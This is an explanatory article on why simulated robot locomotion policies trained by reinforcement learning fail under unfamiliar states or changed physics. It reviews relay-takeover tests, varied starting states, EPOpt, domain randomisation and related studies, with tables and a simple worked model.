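Widely varied starting poses and pushes may both put the robot in states from which no policy could recover. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) avoids this problem by taking its test states from other successful policies. If one policy has run through a state and kept going, the state is manageable, so a second policy that falls from there is brittle in the sense defined earlier.

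Lan and colleagues trained ten policies with each of four algorithms on each of Humanoid, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, 160 in all. They ran each policy for 200 episodes, kept the 100 episodes with the highest returns, and picked five states from each of those episodes. Each of the other policies then had to take over from those states and last for 500 steps without triggering the termination rule. HalfCheetah was unsuitable because it has no such rule.

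The table shows how often a policy fails when it takes over from another that differs only in its random seed. TD3 is a deep method related to SAC. The last column shows how often the original policies failed when they restarted from their own states.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Original policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 60.5% | 81.6% | 0.6–3.9% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 36.9% | 70.1% | 0–0.8% |
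| Hopper | 32.6% | 19.8% | 56.5% | 0.4–0.9% |
| Ant | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 0.6–1.1% |

These rates are very high, given that the robot was only running in a style that the new policy did not share. Nobody had pushed it, changed its body or put it in an awkward pose. The rates also vary widely from pair to pair. For SAC on Humanoid, the standard deviation is 34 percentage points, almost as large as the average.

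Lan and colleagues also tested policies trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful errors in their observations. These did no better overall. On Humanoid, they failed from 77 per cent of the states taken from one another's runs. Ant was easy for every method, which Lan and colleagues attribute to its four legs. However, an episode can continue while Ant is on its back, so some of its failures may not have been counted.

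The termination rule may end some runs that the policy could have saved. To check this, Lan and colleagues let SAC policies continue after a fall and counted a run as failed only if its return over the next 500 steps stayed below 500, compared with a normal return of about 2,800. On Humanoid, the failure rate dropped from 38 to 31 per cent, or to 33 per cent with a threshold of 1,500. Most of the terminated runs were therefore beyond recovery, at least for these policies.

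About 31 per cent of the Humanoid takeovers failed within the first 100 steps, or 1.5 seconds, and 21 per cent within half that time. In the simulations, Lan and colleagues noticed that each policy balances the upper body by holding it in a different posture. A policy that takes over has to move the body from an unfamiliar posture into its own without losing balance, which it has never had to do before. They also plotted the states of six Humanoid policies on a two-dimensional map and found almost no overlap. Such maps can exaggerate the distance between groups, but the failure rates also suggest that the policies' states differ.

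### Practising from old states

If unfamiliar states cause the failures, one remedy is to start some training episodes from them. Lan and colleagues first trained extra SAC policies, then used the states those policies reached as starting points for training a new one. On Humanoid, using states from a single extra policy seemed to make the new policy less robust: it failed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent after ordinary training. They suspect that it overfitted to the one earlier policy. With states from eight policies, the failure rate fell to 11 per cent, and using 16 gave no further improvement. The method requires considerably more training, since producing one robust policy with 16 extra policies takes 17 rounds.

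Their less demanding method, self-trajectory augmentation, reuses states the policy has already visited. A policy's gait changes during training, so its early episodes contain states that it no longer visits. The program stores a state if the next 50 rewards add up to a good score. About nine episodes in ten then begin from a stored state and last only 100 steps, which is long enough because most failures come early. The rest start normally.

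The policy is more likely to fail from some stored states than from others. SAC trains a second network alongside the policy to predict future reward, and on Humanoid its predictions averaged 103 for states from which the policy later failed and 305 for those it survived. The program therefore picks five stored states at random and starts from the one with the lowest prediction. The table shows how often the policies failed when they took over from ordinary SAC policies, and the returns they earned from ordinary starts.

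| Robot | Failures: SAC | Failures: starts from 16 other policies | Failures: starts from own past | Return: SAC | Return: starts from own past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 5,650 | 5,899 |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% | 5,717 | 5,736 |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% | 3,662 | 3,686 |

All the policies in the table trained for three million steps, not counting the 16 extra ones. Robustness to takeovers therefore did not reduce ordinary return. When the program drew a single stored state at random instead of looking for a difficult one, the Humanoid failure rate was 20 per cent.

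SAC already learns from a store of past experience, so Lan and colleagues tried enlarging it to hold everything the policy had ever done. That barely helped on Humanoid, where 34 per cent of takeovers still failed, and on Walker2d the failure rate rose to 41 per cent. Old data show what an earlier version of the policy did in a state, so the policy has to return to that state and act again to learn what its present actions lead to.

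The best figures probably make the method look slightly better than it is. The setting that determines how good a stored state must be differs between robots, and Lan and colleagues compare its values on the same kind of takeover that they report as the result. With Humanoid's setting, the rates would have been 9.6 per cent for Walker2d and 14.1 per cent for Hopper, still less than half those of ordinary SAC. A larger limitation is that the program stores only states from which the robot went on to do well, so this training doesn't teach a fallen robot to get up.

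### Starting in the middle of a motion

Animation research had already used a wide range of starting states for another purpose. Peng and colleagues trained simulated characters in *DeepMimic* (2018) to imitate recorded human movements such as walks, kicks and backflips. They used a method called reference state initialisation, which starts each episode at a random moment of the recording, with the character's pose and speed matching that moment.

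Peng and colleagues use the backflip to illustrate why some training episodes should start partway through a motion. From a standing start, a policy that can't yet land earns less reward by jumping than by staying on the ground, so training does little to encourage the jump. If some episodes start in mid-air, the policy can learn the landing first, and jumping then earns more reward. Peng and colleagues combined these starts with early termination during training. They tested the finished policies from a fixed start without early termination, on a scale where a perfect imitation would score 1.

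| Training | Walk | Spinkick | Sideflip | Backflip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied starts and early termination | 0.980 | 0.848 | 0.823 | 0.791 |
| Early termination only | 0.981 | 0.858 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| Varied starts only | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.355 | 0.379 |

For walking, neither technique made much difference. On the backflip, leaving out the varied starts lowered the score by only 0.06, but the character made a small backwards hop and stayed upright instead of turning over in the air. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the hop is a good example of how a policy can score nearly as well without learning the skill.

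Early termination has the opposite effect here to the one that concerned Rajeswaran and colleagues. Peng and colleagues argue that without it, the early training data would consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity on those states. Early termination makes sense when the aim is a clean backflip, but it gives the policy no practice in getting up. After a fall, their system switched to separate policies trained on recordings of people getting up.

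Peng and colleagues also pushed the characters at the pelvis for 0.2 seconds, halfway through a movement, and increased the force until the character fell. The walking policy withstood 240 newtons forwards and 300 sideways, and the running policy 720 and 300. For a character of 45 kilograms, 240 newtons over that time would change its speed by about 1.1 metres per second, if nothing else acted on it. Training had included no pushes. Peng and colleagues suspect that the policies withstood them mainly because actions varied randomly during training. They did not push a policy trained without varied starts, so the tests don't show whether those starts also helped.

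Varied starting states can even hide a weakness. A policy that begins each episode in a state copied exactly from the recording may never experience the small errors that build up when it performs the whole movement from the beginning. *Track-and-Complete* (2026), which trains humanoid robots from videos, describes this as a limit of reference state initialisation.

### Which starting states help?

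Recent work has mostly used starting states to make hard tasks learnable. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), a drone has to fly through a 60 by 20 centimetre gap tilted at any angle. Its success rate levelled off at 70 per cent when training used ordinary starting states, but reached about 96 per cent with more informative ones and the same billion samples. This improvement in learning does not show how the drone would cope with a gust of wind.

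A wider range of starting states is not always better. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, used a small maze where a moving point must cross a narrow bridge between pits of lava. They took starting states from a few expert runs and favoured those from which the learner's episodes tended to end quickly, since these are probably the dangerous ones. Over 25 seeds, policies trained this way learned far faster, and did much better from a shifted set of starts, than policies trained by drawing from the same expert states with equal probability. The difference therefore came from how often the learner practised from the hard states. The policies in self-trajectory augmentation benefited from a similar preference.

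*BeyondMimic* (2025) applies the idea to humanoid robots that imitate long recordings, by starting more episodes at the moments where the policy does badly. With evenly spread starts, the policy had not learned three long sequences, which included a cartwheel and a spinning jump, after 30,000 rounds of training. With the adaptive starts, it learned them in 8,000 to 10,000. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) uses movements reconstructed from video, some of which no robot could perform. Choosing starts by error would keep returning the policy to those movements, so the paper instead favours moments when the body is moving slowly, whatever the policy's current errors. It also starts some episodes from fallen poses, which the program generates by switching off the simulated motors and letting the robot drop.

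For robot arms, the most useful starts for training are often close to the goal. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports an experiment in which an arm inserts a rod into a hole, with three training runs per setting. When training left out starts near the goal, the success rate from all other starts was zero. When it left out starts in which the arm still has to reach for the rod, success from the remaining starts barely changed. The experiment did not test these policies from the omitted starts, so it shows which states the learner needs in training but not how well it copes with states it has never seen.

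*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing robustness. Its simulated arm starts in four kinds of situation: away from the object, touching it, holding it, or with the object nearly in place. The paper compares it with three methods that were given 100 successful demonstrations and started from a narrower set of states. When random forces disturbed the starting state, the other methods' success rates dropped sharply even under small forces, while the arm with varied starts was hardly affected.

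The methods differ in more than their starts, so this comparison can't establish the cause. In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues kept their own method and narrowed only the range of grasps from which episodes began. The arm learned more slowly and succeeded less often. They also found that training from varied starts requires many simulations running in parallel. With too few, the arm learned to finish the task when it started close to the goal, but not to carry it out from the beginning.

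*ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid policy that is the closest recent match to the prone walker. One network walks, gets up and then resumes the commanded speed. Its training includes fallen and half-risen poses and, unlike the 2017 walker's, sudden changes of velocity that knock the robot over. In simulation it got up in 96.8 per cent of trials and recovered from pushes in 97.0 per cent. The paper's controlled comparisons test the recorded motions and the way the program scores imitation, so the effect of the starting poses is as hard to isolate as it was for the 2017 walker. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025), a real Unitree G1 got up from its back and from its front on six kinds of terrain.

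A designer who chooses fallen poses has to guess how the robot will fall. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains separate recovery policies for HalfCheetah, Ant and a four-legged Go1 robot from heavily randomised states. The HalfCheetah and Go1 policies usually stabilise the robot from these states. But the randomised starts kept the robot face up, and a policy that is still learning its task can leave it face down. A recovery policy may therefore succeed less often in use than it does from the designer's starts. The relay test avoids this guesswork because its states come from robots in motion, but none of those robots have fallen.

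Sometimes a policy is sensitive to its starting position because its observations don't show where the obstacles are. In *Deep Whole-body Parkour* (2026), humanoids imitate movements that involve contact with the scene. Policies without a depth camera needed an almost exact starting position, and a small displacement could end in a catastrophic failure. Training from a wider range of starting positions would be unlikely to fix this on its own, because a robot that can't see an obstacle receives the same observations half a metre away from it as right in front of it, but needs to act differently in the two places.

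## How far can the physics change before a policy fails, and does training on varied physics help?

When a robot's mass or friction changes, there may be no single rule from states to actions that suits both the old robot and the new one. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, showed that for Hopper such a rule exists. (Rajeswaran went on to lead the 2017 study of linear policies and prone walkers.)

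### Hoppers of different weights

Three neural network policies were trained with TRPO, each on a Hopper with a fixed torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 in the simulator's units. Each policy became unstable at masses only slightly different from the one it was trained on, and the robot fell over when it tried to move forward.

A fourth policy trained with a new torso mass in every episode, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. This method, called domain randomisation, draws new physical parameters for each episode so that one policy has to cope with all of them. The policy hopped well at almost every mass in the test and did about as well at each as the specialists did at their own masses. It did this without any information about the mass, so the failures of the three ordinary policies count as brittleness.

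### Training on the worst episodes

The fourth policy also had a different objective. Let $p$ stand for a set of physical parameters, $P$ for the distribution from which the program draws them, and $J_p(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under parameters $p$. Plain domain randomisation maximises the average of $J_p(\pi)$ over all draws. A policy can have a high average and still fall over whenever the torso is heavy, provided that heavy torsos are rare. EPOpt, short for Ensemble Policy Optimization, therefore maximises the average over the worst draws only:

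$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\big[J_p(\pi)\ \big|\ J_p(\pi) \le y\big], \qquad \text{where } \Pr\big(J_p(\pi) \le y\big) = \epsilon$$

The threshold $y$ is the return that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the draws fail to exceed. The average return over those draws is the ordinary average when $\epsilon = 1$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, it becomes the worst case, which engineers optimise in classical robust control. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk.

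In each round of training, the program

1. draws 240 sets of physical parameters from $P$,
2. runs the current policy for one episode with each set,
3. finds the return that marks off the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of the 240 episodes,
4. discards every episode above that return, and
5. updates the policy by TRPO on the episodes that remain, which number 24 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

Here is a hypothetical round with ten episodes and $\epsilon = 0.2$:

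| Torso mass | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 900 | 2,700 | 3,100 | 3,300 | 3,400 | 3,400 | 3,300 | 3,000 | 1,900 | 600 |

The average return is 2,560. EPOpt keeps only the two lowest returns, 600 and 900, which average 750. Suppose a change to the policy would add 100 to each of the eight better returns and subtract 100 from each of the two worst. The average over all ten would rise by 60, so training with plain domain randomisation would encourage the change. EPOpt would discourage it, because the average of the two worst would fall to 650.

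The program ranks single episodes, but the objective is about expected returns. An episode can fall in the worst tenth because of an unlucky random action or a heavy torso, so the updates also train the policy to withstand bad luck under ordinary physics.

Training was unstable when $\epsilon$ was small from the start, because updates based on bad episodes mostly make actions less probable and give the policy little chance to discover good ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100. TRPO evaluates each action against a baseline, which is a prediction of future reward, and this baseline also has to fit the kept episodes. Without a baseline, performance dropped very quickly once training used only the worst episodes.

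They call the method adversarial, but it has no learned opponent, unlike later work that trains a second policy to push the robot.

### What the selection step adds

A second experiment simultaneously varied torso mass, ground friction, foot-joint damping, and joint inertia. The table shows Hopper's returns over a grid of test conditions. The 10th percentile is the return that the policy exceeds in 90% of these conditions.

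| Training | Mean | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 | 3,272 |
| Varied parameters, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 | 3,604 |
| Varied, worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 | 3,567 |
| Varied, worst tenth | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 | 3,396 |
| Varied, worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 | 3,083 |

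A return of about 2,500 roughly corresponds to hopping forward for the whole episode without falling. By that measure, the policy trained on fixed physics fell in more than half of the test conditions. The policy trained on all the episodes with varied physics fell in a quarter to half of the conditions, and the one trained on only the worst tenth of those episodes fell in less than a tenth of the conditions.

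Varied physics accounts for the whole improvement in the mean, which nearly doubled before any selection. The selection step then more than doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5 per cent. Training on the worst half achieved almost nothing, and training on the worst twentieth lowered nearly the whole distribution, including the 10th percentile. The fixed-physics policy doesn't have the best results even in favourable conditions, where one would expect a specialist to do well. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, and differences of a few per cent may not hold if the training is repeated.

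### A mass that never varied

In a further test, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a Hopper policy with the torso mass fixed at 6, varying only friction, damping and joint inertia. They then tested it with other torso masses. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses. It handled far more of them than a policy trained on one fixed set of parameters, but fewer than a policy trained with varied mass as well.

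A policy can therefore gain some robustness to changes in mass without training on different masses. One plausible reason is that unusual friction or damping makes the robot lean too far or land too fast, so the policy learns to correct states that a heavy torso would also produce.

All this assumes that the designer can roughly guess the real robot's parameters. EPOpt has a second part for when the guess is poor. After each episode on the target robot, the program draws many sets of parameters and weights each one by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the recorded movements. The weighted sets give a new distribution $P$, and the policy trains on that. For a target Hopper whose mass and friction were both very improbable under the original distribution, five episodes on the target were enough for a return above 2,500, and 11 were enough for a good policy. Training from scratch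 on the target with TRPO would have taken more than 20,000 episodes.

That comparison doesn't count the many simulated episodes EPOpt uses. The target was also another simulated Hopper, so some pair of mass and friction values described it exactly, which is not true of a real robot.

### Fixed, random and extreme physics

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared EPOpt with ordinary algorithms on six tasks. Four are classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), and keeping a single pendulum upright (Pendulum). The other two, HalfCheetah and Hopper, ran in OpenAI's Roboschool instead of MuJoCo, so their scores are not comparable with those from MuJoCo experiments.

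Each task has three versions. In the fixed version, the parameters keep their default values. In the random version, the program draws each parameter from a range around its default at the start of every episode. Hopper's motor power varies by up to 20 per cent in either direction, its density by 25 per cent and its friction by nearly 38 per cent. The extreme version draws every parameter from two intervals, one on each side of the random range. The pendulum's mass, for example, is 1 in the fixed version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

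The score is the percentage of test episodes in which the policy reaches a goal. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the goal is to travel 20 metres. Three numbers summarise each algorithm:

- The default score comes from training and testing on the fixed version.
- Interpolation comes from training and testing on the random version.
- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three success rates: training on fixed physics and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

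Suppose that these last three rates are 64, 8 and 27 per cent. Then

$$\text{extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{64 \times 8 \times 27} = \sqrt[3]{13{,}824} = 24$$

The ordinary average would be 33. A geometric mean penalises uneven results, and a single rate of zero makes the whole score zero.

Packer and colleagues trained for 15,000 episodes and repeated the entire search for good settings five times. The table gives average success rates in the order default, interpolation, extrapolation. A2C, another standard algorithm, trains a policy alongside a network that predicts reward. RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts two episodes, so it can adapt to the physics in those episodes.

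| Algorithm | All six tasks | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.2 / 70.6 / 48.4 | 96.6 / 95.0 / 38.5 | 85.5 / 39.7 / 10.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 / 85.2 / 59.3 | 99.8 / 99.3 / 53.4 | 58.6 / 80.8 / 21.4 |
| A2C | 78.1 / 76.6 / 63.7 | 85.1 / 92.0 / 40.5 | 15.5 / 11.0 / 1.6 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 / 7.7 / 2.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 / 29.9 / 21.4 | 0 / 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
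| RL² with A2C | 45.8 / 46.3 / 33.5 | 88.0 / 62.5 / 40.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

(The first four rows are for ordinary feed-forward networks. RL² needs a recurrent network.)

PPO scored 85.5 per cent on Hopper with default physics, 39.7 in interpolation and 10.4 in extrapolation. Unfamiliar physics can hardly explain the drop to 39.7 per cent, because those policies had trained on random physics and were tested only on new draws from the same ranges. After 15,000 episodes with three varying parameters, a new draw is close to many seen in training. PPO had not learned to handle the whole range, although one policy could do so, since EPOpt with PPO scored 80.8 per cent after the same number of episodes.

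The low extrapolation scores partly reflect how the benchmark was designed. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a PPO policy trained on fixed physics would do poorly at the corners of the random range and fail completely at the most extreme corners. The benchmark can therefore be used to rank algorithms, but not to estimate how much change in mass or friction a typical policy tolerates.

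Extreme physics is not always difficult. On MountainCar, PPO scored 84 per cent in interpolation and 90 per cent in extrapolation. Packer and colleagues attribute this to the many extreme settings in which the car gets a strong push and climbs the hill in a few steps.

### Do ordinary algorithms generalise better?

The paper's 2019 revision presents as its key finding that ordinary algorithms generalise better than methods designed to improve generalisation. Its table contradicts this for EPOpt with PPO, which scores 85.2 in interpolation and 59.3 in extrapolation, compared with 70.6 and 48.4 for plain PPO. The paper's conclusion names this combination as an exception.

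The averages exaggerate the lead of EPOpt with PPO, however. Plain PPO never learned Pendulum, even with fixed physics, where it scored zero and EPOpt with PPO scored 100. Pendulum accounts for about half of the interpolation gap and more than four-fifths of the extrapolation gap. Hopper accounts for nearly all the rest of the interpolation gap. On the other four tasks, the two methods differ by 0.2 points on average.

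Hopper is the task that matters most here, but its results vary widely between runs. EPOpt's default score of 58.6 has a standard deviation of 47.5 over five runs, about what you would get if three runs succeeded almost every time and two failed completely. EPOpt's interpolation score has a standard deviation of 29, compared with 17 for PPO.

EPOpt with A2C failed for a different reason. It scored zero on both robots even with fixed physics, so it had no skill that could generalise. The two methods may be a bad match, because EPOpt ranks complete episodes, whereas A2C normally updates the policy every few steps (5 to 15 here). RL²'s recurrent network may have lowered its scores, since plain PPO with a recurrent network dropped from 96.6 to 20.2 per cent on the default HalfCheetah and from 85.5 per cent to zero on Hopper. RL²'s low scores are therefore weak evidence against policies that adapt.

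The extrapolation score also puts EPOpt at a disadvantage. Two of the score's three success rates come from policies trained on fixed physics, where EPOpt has no difficult bodies to select and can only select episodes with unlucky starts or actions. A fairer test of EPOpt would use only the third rate, which comes from policies trained on random physics and tested on extreme physics.

The results suggest that special methods are harder to train, and several combinations didn't produce a working policy within 15,000 episodes. EPOpt did train when combined with PPO, and it then did at least as well as PPO alone on both robots on every measure except Hopper's default score. A2C has the best average extrapolation score, 63.7 per cent, but only because of the classic control problems, and it barely learned Hopper at all. The results also support plain domain randomisation, since PPO handled random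 physics on HalfCheetah almost as well as the default without any special objective. Varied physics doesn't always help, though. Researchers who tried it on Walker2d found no gain in robustness.

In videos, HalfCheetahs trained on random or extreme physics leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps. Packer and colleagues suggest that this gait is slower but less likely to end in a fall when the motors are unexpectedly strong. Some of these cheetahs also recovered after landing on their faces.

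### Changes that training never included

Training can vary the terrain as well as masses and friction. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) kept the robot's body the same and generated a new obstacle course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, ramps or walls. They rewarded mainly forward speed and gave no specific reward for jumping or crouching. In MuJoCo, a two-dimensional walker still learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms.

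Heess and colleagues tested whether such training also protects against other changes. They trained the walker and a four-legged robot either on flat ground or on hurdles, then changed the friction, added rubble, altered the strength of the motors or tilted the ground. The policies' observations did not include any of these changes. The policies trained on hurdles tended to keep more of their return, in some cases notably more.

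As in EPOpt's result with the unvaried torso mass, practice with one kind of difficulty helped with another. However, the evidence is thin. Heess and colleagues compared policies they had selected as "representative", and plotted normalised returns without a measure of variation between training runs. They described the humanoid's robustness as moderately large, judging from videos of test courses with see-saws and random forces on the torso.

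Variety in training does not protect against everything. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, explain why by rewriting the equations of motion. They keep the robot's original masses and friction and collect all the effects of new parameters $p$ in one additional torque:

$$M(q)\,\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q}) + G(q) + \tau_{\text{contact}}(s) = \tau_{\text{motor}} + \tau_p(s)$$

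Here $q$ is the joint positions, $M$ the original masses and inertias, $C$ the forces that depend on velocity, $G$ gravity, and $\tau_{\text{contact}}$ contact with the ground. A heavier leg acts like the standard leg with an extra torque $\tau_p(s)$ that depends on how the robot is moving. Domain randomisation trains the policy against a range of such torques, but only those that the simulator's adjustable parameters can produce. If the simulator's joints are rigid, for example, the policy never trains against the torques that a springy joint would add.

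Cha and colleagues tested this on a simulation of TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 centimetres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. The three policies had trained with varied friction, masses, motor strength, damping and several other quantities. When the researchers added springs to the joints, two policies fell and the third stayed upright but made no progress. On soft, uneven ground and with altered feet, all three fell within 6 seconds.

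Their alternative generates the extra torque with a small neural network whose weights are redrawn at random for each episode. The network is never trained and serves only to supply more varied disturbances than the parameters can. Policies trained this way kept walking on the soft ground. With springs in the joints, they reached 0.36 metres per second when commanded to walk at 0.8.

They also tested both methods in simulation with 2,048 robots at a time. Ordinary domain randomisation kept the robot up in 94.1 per cent of episodes with the parameter ranges from its training and in 89.5 per cent with wider ranges. For the method with random networks, the figures were 99.7 and 98.4 per cent. Cha and colleagues describe the wider ranges as a 10 per cent expansion, but their appendix lists some that grew by much more, such as the gains of the joint controllers. The 4.6-point drop for ordinary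 domain randomisation therefore reflects more than a 10 per cent change in the physics.

### How wide should the range be?

Widening the training range to cover unfamiliar physics can make a policy worse on the standard robot. A policy that can't observe the mass has to choose actions that are acceptable for both light and heavy robots, and these may not be the best actions for the standard one. A wider range also gives the policy more to learn.

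Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, varied mainly the width of the physics ranges used in training. They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of the dynamics, on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each task had one training setup with fixed physics and four with progressively wider ranges. The table gives the ranges as multiples of the default values. A fifth parameter, damping, varied in the same way.

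| | Mass | Motor strength | Friction | Limb length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | 0.85–1.15 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate training | 0.80–1.20 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad training | 0.70–1.30 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive training | 0.50–1.80 | 0.50–1.60 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
| Test near the default | 0.85–1.15 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
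| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

In the test near the default, training on narrow ranges often beat training on fixed physics, but wider ranges could reduce the gain. More surprisingly, broad and extensive training did not consistently beat narrow or moderate training in the shifted test, even though they covered all of its values. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, narrow training did well with all three algorithms, although every parameter in the test lay outside its range. SAC gained a lot from varied physics when it controlled a walker. No algorithm had a consistent advantage.

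Hamed and colleagues point out that a wider range spreads the training more thinly, and their ranges imply that this effect is large. If the program draws the five parameters independently, all five fall inside the narrow ranges in only about one broad training episode in 38 and one extensive episode in 600. All five fall within the shifted test's ranges in only about 3 per cent of broad training episodes, so a policy can train on a range that contains the test and still get little practice with robots like those in the test.

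The study does not separate the effect of this shortage of practice from the effect of making one policy compromise between different bodies. Longer training would fix only the shortage. The study also takes each result from the best of several training runs, which hides how often training on a wide range goes wrong.

Cha and colleagues trained humanoids to walk under three ranges of physics variation. The masses of the robot's parts varied by up to 20, 40 or 60 per cent in either direction, and the ranges for most other parameters widened too. With default parameters, the typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training on the narrowest range, 0.20 after the middle range and 0.27 after the widest. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

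Cha and colleagues attribute the loss at the wide setting to more conservative behaviour. The poor result at the narrow setting needs another explanation, because a policy trained close to the default parameters should do well with exactly those parameters. The most likely one is that the policies were trained in the Isaac Gym simulator but tested in MuJoCo, which computes contacts differently, so even the "default" robot had unfamiliar physics. The middle setting also had an advantage, since Cha and colleagues had adjusted its ranges to balance robustness against accuracy on the default robot.

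A smaller experiment in *GzDRL* (2026) trained policies to balance a pendulum on a flying quadrotor. A policy trained with mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10 per cent scored 398 points during training, compared with 428 for a policy trained with fixed physics. On 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the first policy scored 643 and the second 440. The 7 per cent gap in training does not reliably show how much varied training lowers performance on the standard quadrotor, because the two policies were training on different physics. Testing both on the standard quadrotor would show this.

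The loss in performance from training on varied physics therefore depends on the task, and no formula gives the right range of variation in advance. A review, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), reports that researchers still choose ranges largely by trial and error. It considers conservative training worthwhile when the target is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, but otherwise an unnecessary sacrifice of performance. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's important properties first and varying only what remains uncertain. It also warns against implausible combinations of parameters, which can teach a policy to cope with robots that could never exist.

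Changes in the physics can also be measured after the initial training. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) starts with a policy for a two-legged robot of about 19 kilograms, trained with extra loads of up to 3 kilograms. For a 15-kilogram load, the method learns a model of the changed dynamics and trains the policy further in that model, instead of widening the original range to include that load.

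## Why does a high-scoring policy break so easily?

A robot whose state is a single number is enough to show how a policy can earn almost the highest possible return and still fail when the mass changes. Let $x$ be how far the robot leans. Left alone, the lean grows by 20 per cent at every step. A motor can push back with a force $u$ between −1 and 1, which has less effect on a heavier robot:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + \frac{u_t}{m}$$

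During training, the mass $m$ is 1. Each episode starts at a random $x$ within 0.005 of zero, lasts at most 1,000 steps, and ends early if $|x|$ exceeds 1. The reward at each step is $1 - x^2$. The policy is $u = -kx$, with one weight, $k$, and the motor clips any force beyond its limits.

Below those limits, each step multiplies the lean by $1.2 - k/m$. The lean shrinks toward zero if this factor is between −1 and 1, so at $m = 1$ any $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2 is stable. The table compares two such policies, both starting from a lean of 0.005.

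| | $k = 0.25$ | $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Factor at $m = 1$ | 0.95 | 0 |
| Return at $m = 1$ | 999.99974 | 999.99998 |
| Factor at $m = 1.3$ | 1.008 | 0.277 |
| Length of episode at $m = 1.3$ | about 690 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Return at $m = 1.3$ | 627 | 999.99997 |

We call the policy with $k = 0.25$ brittle to the heavier mass because another policy for the same robot works with both masses. It also fails slowly, with a lean of still only 0.05 after 300 steps on the heavier robot.

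The other policy, with $k = 1.2$, fails after 30 steps if the mass drops to 0.5, because it overshoots by more each time. The policy with $k = 0.25$ works well at that mass. A policy with $k = 0.6$ is stable at every mass from about 0.27 to 3, which covers both changes.

Some failures would happen under any policy, so they aren't evidence of brittleness. When $|x|$ is above 5 at $m = 1$, the lean grows by more than 1 per step, so even the motor's full force can't bring it back. At $m = 1.3$, the limit is about 3.85.

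### The return hardly separates the two policies

At $m = 1$, the returns in the table differ by about 0.0002 points out of 1,000. If training only maximizes return, this difference provides almost no incentive to move from $k = 0.25$ to $k = 1.2$, and a researcher comparing scores could not tell the two policies apart.

More disturbance during training makes the difference larger. If episodes started anywhere between −1 and 1, the policies' average returns would differ by about 3 points. If episodes started near zero but a random force with a standard deviation of 0.05 acted at every step, $k = 0.25$ would lose about 26 points and $k = 1.2$ only 2.5. The weaker policy loses more because it lets the effects of successive forces build up. This fits what Peng and colleagues suspected, that random variation in the actions during training helped their animated characters withstand pushes.

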